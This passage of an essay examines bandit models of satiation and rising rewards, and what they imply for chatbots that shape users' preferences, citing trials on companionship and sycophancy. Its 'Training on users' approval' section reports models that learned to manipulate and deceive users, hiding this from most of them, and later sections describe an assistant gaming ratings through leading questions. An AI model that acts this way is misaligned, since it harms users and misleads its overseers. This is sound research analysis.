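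If a habit explains the results, veterans should rank the months the same way as newcomers who know what to expect. If the conversations changed people's preferences, veterans should still disagree with informed newcomers after a month's rest. If neither signal measures a preference, people whose enjoyment fell and sadness grew should rank the months much like everyone else.

The researchers asked participants at the start to describe their ideal assistant on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Asking again at the end would have been an easy first check, although these questions are about an assistant's character, not a whole course of use.

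The month of conversations seems to have done little for participants' wellbeing. On standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social ties, people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models ended with similar scores. Those who discussed emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Compared with people in the single-conversation trial, the political group did a little better and the emotional group about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time without doing direct harm, but people were not randomly assigned between the two trials being compared. Participants still rated the relationship-seeking models 4 points more engaging at the twentieth conversation, so a system that maximised these ratings would have kept offering them.

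### Learning what a chatbot is like

In another trial, researchers did ask people the same question at the start and at the end. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report on 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name more than one option. The share who chose a chatbot rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who chose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. An earlier paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), used the same trial to study loneliness and dependence.

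The shift depended on what people had talked about. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. The share choosing a chatbot rose by 11.6 percentage points after personal conversations and 9.5 after free-choice ones, but fell by 1.2 after impersonal ones. All three groups answered the question twice, so repetition is unlikely to explain the shift. The final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. It left out people who missed tasks or used the chatbot too little, and this probably removed a larger share of those who had come to like the chatbot less.

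Participants answered the same question, but this was not a same-sequence test because they said what they would do next rather than ranking complete sequences. A person who has confided in a chatbot for a month answers from a different history than a newcomer. The result therefore shows a change in next-step preferences, which is consistent with both readings.

Learning could explain much of it, as two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest. The 944 participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People who got the AI raised their rating of its emotional support by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. After the conversation, even those who had preferred a human rated the AI as highly as those who had preferred an AI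 rated it beforehand.

Participants then said whom they would choose next time. Among those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1 percent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that the choice is path-dependent, meaning that past experience shapes it, and they worry about a gradual drift away from human company. But the group sizes show that about 68 percent of the people who got an AI, and 62 percent of those who got a human, had originally asked for an AI. Talking to an AI therefore barely changed the share who preferred one, while talking to a stranger cut it by about 17 points. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly, but most of the change seems to have been towards humans. People who talked to strangers found them much less judgmental than expected, so they are more likely to have learned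 something about strangers in five minutes than to have acquired a new fundamental preference.

Ratings can also fall and then recover. Hwang, Li and colleagues (*How AI Companionship Develops*, 2025) recruited people who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.ai. Once a week for four weeks, 110 of them talked to a plain chatbot and answered the same questions about it that they had answered about their own companion. Their answers about the two were fairly similar in the first week. The gap widened on 16 of 22 measures in the second week and then narrowed. On attachment, for instance, the plain chatbot scored 0.30 points lower than the companion on a seven-point scale in the first week, then 0.79, 0.37 and 0.24 points lower in the next three.

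Neither simple satiation nor a steadily rising reward fits this pattern. Hwang, Li and colleagues think that people at first carried over their impressions of their own companion. If so, the dip could be a correction, as people found the new chatbot more basic. They may then have grown attached to it, but the chatbot was also building up a record of their conversations, so by the fourth week it was no longer quite the same item. Only 84 people remained by that point, and if disappointed users dropped out first, the averages would have recovered anyway. Without randomisation or a comparison group, we can't tell these explanations apart.

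The same problem affects studies of ordinary users. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used a chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to be using one at the follow-up. Among the 439 people who took part in the follow-up, sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. A company's log of continuing users leaves out many people who lost interest. If average ratings in such a log rise, a modeller might infer that users acquired a taste for the chatbot when the unhappy users have left.

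### Flattery and its effect on other relationships

A chatbot can also change the value of talking to other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. It defines sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning. The studies compared a sycophantic version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides.

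In one study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of these versions and then imagined raising it with a friend, relative or partner. People who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make the other person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The second effect looks like satiation that spreads to a similar item, as when listening to a lot of rock lowers the reward for pop-rock. But someone with a fixed preference for one supportive conversation per problem would give the same answer, without valuing their friends any less.

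In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, researchers assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none at all. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about situations where easy agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from people close to them. The gap between these ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), though they spent about as much time with others.

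The results show that people are readier to take their problems to a flattering chatbot than to a neutral one, but they may have had this preference all along rather than acquiring it over three weeks of flattery. The difference appeared early and persisted, whereas a preference that shifted a little with each conversation should have produced a growing gap. The study also has no proper before-and-after comparison for this measure, because the opening survey asked about an AI chatbot in general and the weekly ones asked about the particular chatbot that the person was using.

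The drop in social satisfaction needs a different explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that it depended on how close the chatbot came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did, rather than on how understood the chatbot made them feel. Participants may have begun to judge their friends by a higher standard. This too is compatible with a fixed preference, since enjoyment in the habit model depends on what people are used to.

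Over three weeks in this study, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot and, to a lesser extent, by the neutral one. In the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, the feeling of being understood declined with every version of the model. The topics may explain the difference, since half of the British participants spent the month debating policy instead of discussing their own problems. Either way, a modeller can't assume that all of a chatbot's appealing qualities wear off at the same rate.

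In the final study, 500 people had a short exchange with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without knowing which was which. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

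This is again a next-step preference, which people formed after sending three messages to each version. The evidence about social satisfaction comes from other participants, who had no choice of chatbot. We therefore don't know whether people would still choose the sycophantic version if they expected to enjoy their friends' company a little less after three weeks. We also don't know whether people who had spent three weeks with the sycophantic version would prefer that to three weeks with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues propose testing whether warnings about such consequences change people's choice, which would help answer the first question.

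### Training on users' approval

In all these studies, the researchers decided how the chatbot would behave. If a company trains a chatbot on users' approval, the users' reactions also shape its behaviour, and it may learn to win approval in ways that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else, which would make the problem hard to notice. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

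None of this required the users' preferences to change. In the experiment with few susceptible users, models gained reward by identifying people whose approval was already a poor guide to their interests. They could not gain reward by changing a user's state, because each conversation was a single exchange. A penalty on preference shifts, such as the one that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed for recommender systems, would not have prevented this behavior.

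In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher rate of thumbs-up than usual. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts human approval and supplies the reward during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for distortion.

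Other work helps explain why approval is an unreliable target. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic replies are over-represented among the original model's highest-scoring replies. *Position* (2026), an essay that calls for optimising models for users' wellbeing, argues that short-term evaluations reward affirmation. It cites OpenAI's decision to withdraw overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare.

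Sharma and colleagues also found users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". On the change reading, the user's preferences changed between sending the message and regretting it, so a designer has to decide whether the earlier or later judgment counts. On the fixed-preference reading, the user had always wanted to speak in their own voice and misjudged the draft. The fixed-preference reading fits the users' own words better, since some said they should have listened to their intuition. But the researchers could see regret only when a user mentioned it to Claude, so they can't say how common it was among people who had given a thumbs-up.

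## Which bandit results hold for capable assistants

In trials with chatbots, researchers found rewards that rise and fall with use, as they do in bandit models. Only some theorems about bandits carry over to capable assistants. Results showing that something can happen, for example that a system can lose reward by always choosing the best immediate option, do carry over, because a capable assistant can face the same simple situation, such as recommending songs. Guarantees that a method is always best, or never loses more than a certain amount, hold only where all their assumptions hold, and an assistant that converses, remembers and acts over long tasks breaks most of them.

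### Taking the best immediate option

A greedy system always takes the highest immediate reward, so with songs A and B it plays AAB instead of ABA. In the rebounding-bandits paper, Leqi and colleagues give another example with two items. Item 1 gives 5 points when fresh. Item 2 gives 5.75 when fresh, keeps half its satiation from one round to the next (γ = 0.5), and loses 1 point per unit of satiation (λ = 1). Over three rounds, a greedy system plays item 2 for 5.75 and then 5.25. In the last round both items give 5, so the total is 16 either way. If the system instead plays item 1 in the second round, item 2 recovers to 5.5 for the third, and the total is 16.25.

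In the general version, item 2 starts far enough ahead that it falls level with item 1 only in the last of T rounds. The greedy system makes only one mistake, so it loses γ − γ^(T−1), which is less than one point however long the session is.

But the loss can also grow with every round. With songs A and B from the earlier examples, a greedy system soon settles into alternating between them and averages about 8.08 points a round. Playing A only every third round gives A more time to recover and averages about 8.14, so the greedy system loses about 60 points over 1,000 rounds. Ann and colleagues prove that such cases exist with both satiation and rising rewards, even if the system knows everything about how the user responds.

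An assistant that chooses each reply to get the best rating for that message is greedy in the same sense, so this warning applies to it. But we can't infer from the examples how often greedy choices are mistakes, or how bad those mistakes are. When someone asks for the time of the next train, the best immediate answer is probably the best answer overall.

### Rotating among identical items

Playing the items in rotation gives the highest possible total if they all have the same base reward and satiation parameters, and satiation follows the formula without random noise (Theorem 1 in the same paper). Any two plays of the same song, d rounds apart, reduce the total by λγ^d, so the system should keep them as far apart as it can. With two songs that both behave like song A, alternating for four rounds gives 10, 10, 9 and 9, a total of 38, while playing one song twice and then the other twice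 gives 36. A greedy system rotates automatically in this case, so it doesn't need to know the parameters.

The theorem requires the items to be identical, and the satiation model requires them to be separate, so that hearing one song doesn't make the listener tired of another. Leqi and colleagues acknowledge that a diner who is sick of one pizzeria would probably avoid other pizzerias too. Their comics experiment is also a reason for caution, because daily readers gave higher ratings when the comics were grouped by genre.

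With an assistant, the value of one kind of reply depends even more on which other kinds came before it. Suppose it can explain algebra with diagrams, worked examples or analogies. Rotating among them might relieve boredom, but a student may need three worked examples in a row before a diagram helps. Spacing out repetition still makes sense when the options are about equally good and the user tires of each separately, but the theorem doesn't show that assistants should rotate in general.

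### Looking a few steps ahead

Planning a whole session can take too much computing, so Leqi and colleagues also study a system that plans w rounds at a time. At the start of each block, it finds the best sequence for that block, given how tired the user is of each item. Their Theorem 2 says that over T rounds, this system falls short of the best complete plan by at most

⌈T/w⌉ × λγ(1 − γ^(T−w)) / (1 − γ)²

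Here ⌈T/w⌉ is the number of blocks, and λ and γ are the largest values for any item. The system loses points because it ignores the satiation that each block leaves for later ones. Satiation fades, so what remains from one block can lower the total by at most about λγ/(1 − γ)². With song A's values this is 8 points, so over 30 rounds in blocks of ten the loss is at most 24, out of a total of about 245.

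If γ were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limit would be about 949 points. Even a listener who never tired of song A would give only 300 points over 30 rounds, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

This is a serious problem for assistants, because many of their effects fade slowly or not at all. Someone who has learned a language or lost trust in an adviser won't return to their starting state after a few rounds. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Early in a long task, an assistant may also send an email that causes trouble weeks later. A system that plans in short blocks has no incentive to account for effects beyond the current block.

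Designers also can't solve the problem just by making the blocks longer. Carroll and colleagues proved that a long enough horizon can make it worthwhile to change the user for the sake of later rewards. The horizon matters at least as much for an assistant as for a bandit, but no theorem gives a safe length.

### Giving up reward early

When items' rewards rise with use, the best plan may start with low rewards. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) restates an earlier theorem by Hoda Heidari and colleagues that if each item's reward depends only on its own number of plays and never falls, the best plan is to choose one item and play it in every round. This is why the best plan for items C and D was to play only C when there were five rounds and only D when there were four.

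A system that doesn't know the rewards in advance has a harder problem. The first play of C gives only 2, and the reward might later rise to 8 or stay at 2. The system may miss the rise if it gives up, or waste the session if it persists. Metelli and colleagues prove that no learning method can always avoid a large loss. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one more play can raise an item's reward by at most g, any method has cases where it loses at least about gT/12 over T rounds. *Combinatorial Rising Bandits* (2024) uses a similar proof, with two problems that look the same for the first third of the session but call for opposite choices, so any method will do badly in one of them.

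It seems natural to assume that gains never increase with practice. C meets this condition, with gains of 3, 3, 0 and 0 between plays. After seeing rewards of 2 and 5, a system could then infer that the third play will give at most 8 and the fourth at most 11. Metelli and colleagues built an algorithm that uses such upper limits to decide whether to try an item again, and it does well if the gains soon shrink to almost nothing. But in *Rising Rested Bandits*, Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024) proved that even under this assumption, there are cases where any method loses at least about T/64.

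The basic lesson that short-term sacrifices can be worthwhile carries over to assistants. For example, a dull month of grammar exercises may be worth it for someone who wants to read novels in Spanish. It is still hard to tell early on which sacrifices will be worth making. But an assistant has an advantage over the systems in the proofs, which learn only from rewards, because it can also use what it knows about other learners or what the user says about their aims.

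The advice to stick to one item doesn't hold for capable assistants, because one activity can raise the value of another. Suppose a grammar lesson always gives 3 points, while a chapter of a Spanish novel gives 2 points to a beginner and 9 to someone who has had two lessons. Over four rounds, four lessons give 12 points and four chapters give 8, but two lessons followed by two chapters give 24. The user may also practise with a friend, which raises the value of the novel without any action by the assistant.

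### Estimating the user from a log

So far we have mostly assumed that the designer knows how the user responds. Leqi and colleagues also show how to estimate the user's responses. Their algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, plays each item many times in a row, estimates that item's parameters, and then plans with the estimates.

Song A shows how the estimation works. Four plays in a row give rewards of 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, which fall short of the first reward by 0, 2, 3 and 3.5. Each shortfall is half the previous one plus 2, so γ is 1/2 and λγ is 2, which makes λ 4. When the ratings are noisy, the algorithm finds the line that best fits the data, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of plays.

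The algorithm spends about T^(2/3) rounds on this. In a session of 1,000 rounds with two songs, it plays each song about 50 times in a row. The listener would find this tedious but would recover, at least in the model. Experiments on people are harder to justify when the effects last. To estimate the effect of flattery on a user's judgement in this way, a designer would have to make the assistant flatter the user dozens of times. An algorithm for rising rewards could do more harm. If a user gradually warmed to conspiracy content, the algorithm would keep showing it because the user's approval was growing.

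Using existing logs would avoid new experiments, but the estimates rely on an assumed formula for how the user responds. Leqi and colleagues' method requires evenly spaced plays of the same item. Ann and colleagues allow similar items to affect one another, but their guarantee requires the designer to know how many past actions matter, how those actions combine, and how the user's underlying interest translates into clicks or ratings.

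Nobody knows a formula like this for a person who talks to an assistant every day. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), a simulator of people who use recommender systems, describes each user's state with three numbers between 0 and 1, for cognitive reserve, emotional satisfaction and self-congruence (roughly, how well the content fits the user's self-image). These numbers are modelling assumptions, and there is no evidence that three are enough. An assistant also rarely takes exactly the same action twice. When it explains a theorem a second time, the explanation is different and the user has already heard the first one, so there may be no repeated plays to fit a line through.

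### More ways to change a rating

A bandit chooses from a list of actions that its designer wrote, while an assistant composes its own replies and can take actions nobody listed, so it has many more ways to affect a reward. Suppose a newcomer's rating of item C rises from 2 to 8. In a bandit model, this happens because they have heard C more often. An assistant could get the same result by teaching them to follow the music's structure. It could also tell them falsely that experts despise D, make D harder to find, or ask for the rating just after complimenting them.

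These actions change different things: the listener's ability or taste, their beliefs, their options, and the feedback itself. Kanwal and Tran note that a system can't observe beliefs or preferences directly and must infer both from what the user says and does. A designer who has only a log of ratings of C can't tell which of these things changed. As in a bandit model, the system's own choices partly produce the rewards it receives, but the designer now has many more possible causes to consider.

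An assistant can also affect people without changing their ratings. Someone who has an assistant write all their reports may rate every report highly while slowly losing the ability to write one. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticises current training methods for language models because they count only people's immediate preferences and don't penalise harm that builds up over a long time. It proposes measuring such effects, including the loss of skills, and using the measurements as feedback or limits during training. This would help with the harms that designers think to measure.

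Even a complete record of people's ratings can differ from what they think of the whole experience. In the comics experiment, Leqi and colleagues also tried several standard bandit algorithms and let some participants choose their own genres. Afterwards they asked participants whether the sequence had captured their preferences well.

| How the system chose 50 comics | Average total rating | Said the sequence captured their preferences well |
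|---|---|---|
| Tried each genre, then kept to the best | 324.5 | 77% |
| Favoured genres that might still prove best (UCB) | 323.7 | 75% |
| Let participants choose | 319.4 | 81% |
| Rotated the genres | 316.5 | 78% |
| Picked by sampling from its current estimates (Thompson sampling) | 312.4 | 73% |
| Usually picked the best so far, sometimes a random genre | 307.6 | 80% |
| Showed the genres in blocks | 301.6 | 63% |

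Blocks did worst by both measures, but the two measures rank the rest quite differently. Each group had only 38 to 74 people, so most of the differences could be due to chance, and Leqi and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. Still, the sequence with the highest sum of ratings isn't necessarily the one people will think suited them best.

Presuming that a user's preferences are fixed is reasonable for songs, but much less so for an assistant that discusses politics, work and family with someone for years. The person's preferences over histories may still be the same, but a designer would need evidence, such as a same-sequence test, before assuming this.

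### Users who steer the system

In a bandit model, the user responds to each item without considering how the response will affect what comes next. Real users sometimes try to influence later items. Someone at work may skip a song they love because they want the service to play calmer music. A modeller who reads the skip as satiation will misjudge how quickly this person tires of the song.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how much foresight this kind of steering requires. In the model, an algorithm tries to keep people engaged for as long as possible. It can recommend tempting content, which holds everyone's attention longer, or other content that some users find more rewarding. A rational part of the user decides whether to engage, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The algorithm infers each user's type from people's past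 choices.

Suppose the tempting content is worth 8 points to a user and the other content is worth 10. If enough other people like the tempting content, the algorithm will recommend it by default, and the user has to refuse it to get anything else. Refusing costs 8 points now and gains 2 in each later round, so it pays only if the user looks more than five rounds ahead. In general, the critical horizon is

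r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(a) is the value of the tempting content and r(b) the value of the better content. If these were 9 and 10, the user would have to look more than ten rounds ahead. A user who is less patient accepts everything, and the algorithm in effect aligns the user with its own goal.

A signal that takes the user a little effort can help. Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button that takes 1 point of effort to use, and the tempting content holds attention twice as long as the better content. If the tempting content is worth 8 to the user and the better content is worth 10, the button lowers the critical horizon from 5 rounds to 3.5, because the user can show what they want without refusing the tempting content every time.

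Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot might keep people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Patients could discourage this by declining to engage. A patient can also ask a capable assistant to be more critical. That takes less effort than the button, but it works only if the designers have trained the assistant to follow such requests rather than to prolong the conversation.

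The model also assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that their interests stay the same during a session. Steering protects users less well when either assumption fails. A newcomer to C doesn't know that it will give 8 points by the third play. And if an assistant changes someone's interests, they may no longer want to steer away from the result, even if they would have before.

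### Asking the user

A bandit has to infer what people want from their responses, but an assistant can ask them, which might resolve many of these difficulties. It could ask a newcomer whether they would like to acquire a taste for difficult jazz. It could also ask the sated listener to rate the whole playlist, which would supply some of the cross-evaluations missing from a log. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) argues that direct questions give users more control than passive observation does. It also reports that training a language model to ask better questions led to more accurate user profiles.

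This is an advantage, but an assistant has to ask about the right things. In a transcript in *Beyond expert users* (2026), GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, asked someone 20 questions about films, 14 of which repeated requirements the person had already stated. In another conversation, the model stopped asking after the user said they were flexible about most of the remaining details, although the user might have cared about some of them after a little thought. These are only two examples from one model, and better training may well correct such habits.

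The best kind of question also depends on how clear the user's preferences are. In a user study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants mostly favoured questions about general attributes early in a conversation and concrete items to react to later. Similarly, a newcomer may be able to say whether they enjoy intricate music before they have a useful opinion about C.

A more serious worry is that asking people about their preferences can change them. Kanwal and Tran conclude from research on decisions that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the facts are the same. People also often value an option more highly after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Asking a newcomer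 to choose between C and D could therefore create some of the preference that the assistant is trying to discover.

Researchers have also shaped people's answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method assumes a formula that links these judgements to what people value. Participants gave answers that fitted the formula better when researchers trained them to judge in the way it assumes or changed the wording of the question, though the wording had a clear effect only in some cases. This shows that the people who design the questions have some control over the answers. It doesn't show that anyone's values changed, and a clearer question can make answers more accurate.

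An assistant trained on approval could learn to use that control. Suppose users rate it 9 when they asked for a short summary and 6 when they asked for a thorough analysis. If the assistant asks a neutral question first, 40 percent of users choose the summary and the average rating is 7.2. If it asks a leading question, 80 percent choose the summary and the average is 8.4. The assistant gets a better score without improving either kind of answer, and every answer in the log still matches what the user asked for.

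Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the ratings that follow a question from rewarding the choice of wording, or by having a separate system ask the questions. They can also test different wordings on randomly chosen users. Researchers could adapt the design of *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions. Its assistant asks about only two of the three decisions in a scenario, so researchers can compare decisions with and without a question.

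It also matters when the assistant asks. Bob would sincerely ask for more conspiracy content once converted, so the assistant should have asked him before that. If it did, and his answers before and after conflict, the assistant knows that his earlier and later selves disagree, but asking hasn't settled the disagreement.

Some users may have no earlier preference. A newcomer might say yes to "Would you like to learn to enjoy difficult jazz?" and no to "Would you sit through two songs you dislike in order to enjoy difficult jazz later?" If their answers keep changing with the wording, they may not yet have a settled ranking of the two sequences. A service that records only the yes would be wrong to treat it as a fixed preference for C.
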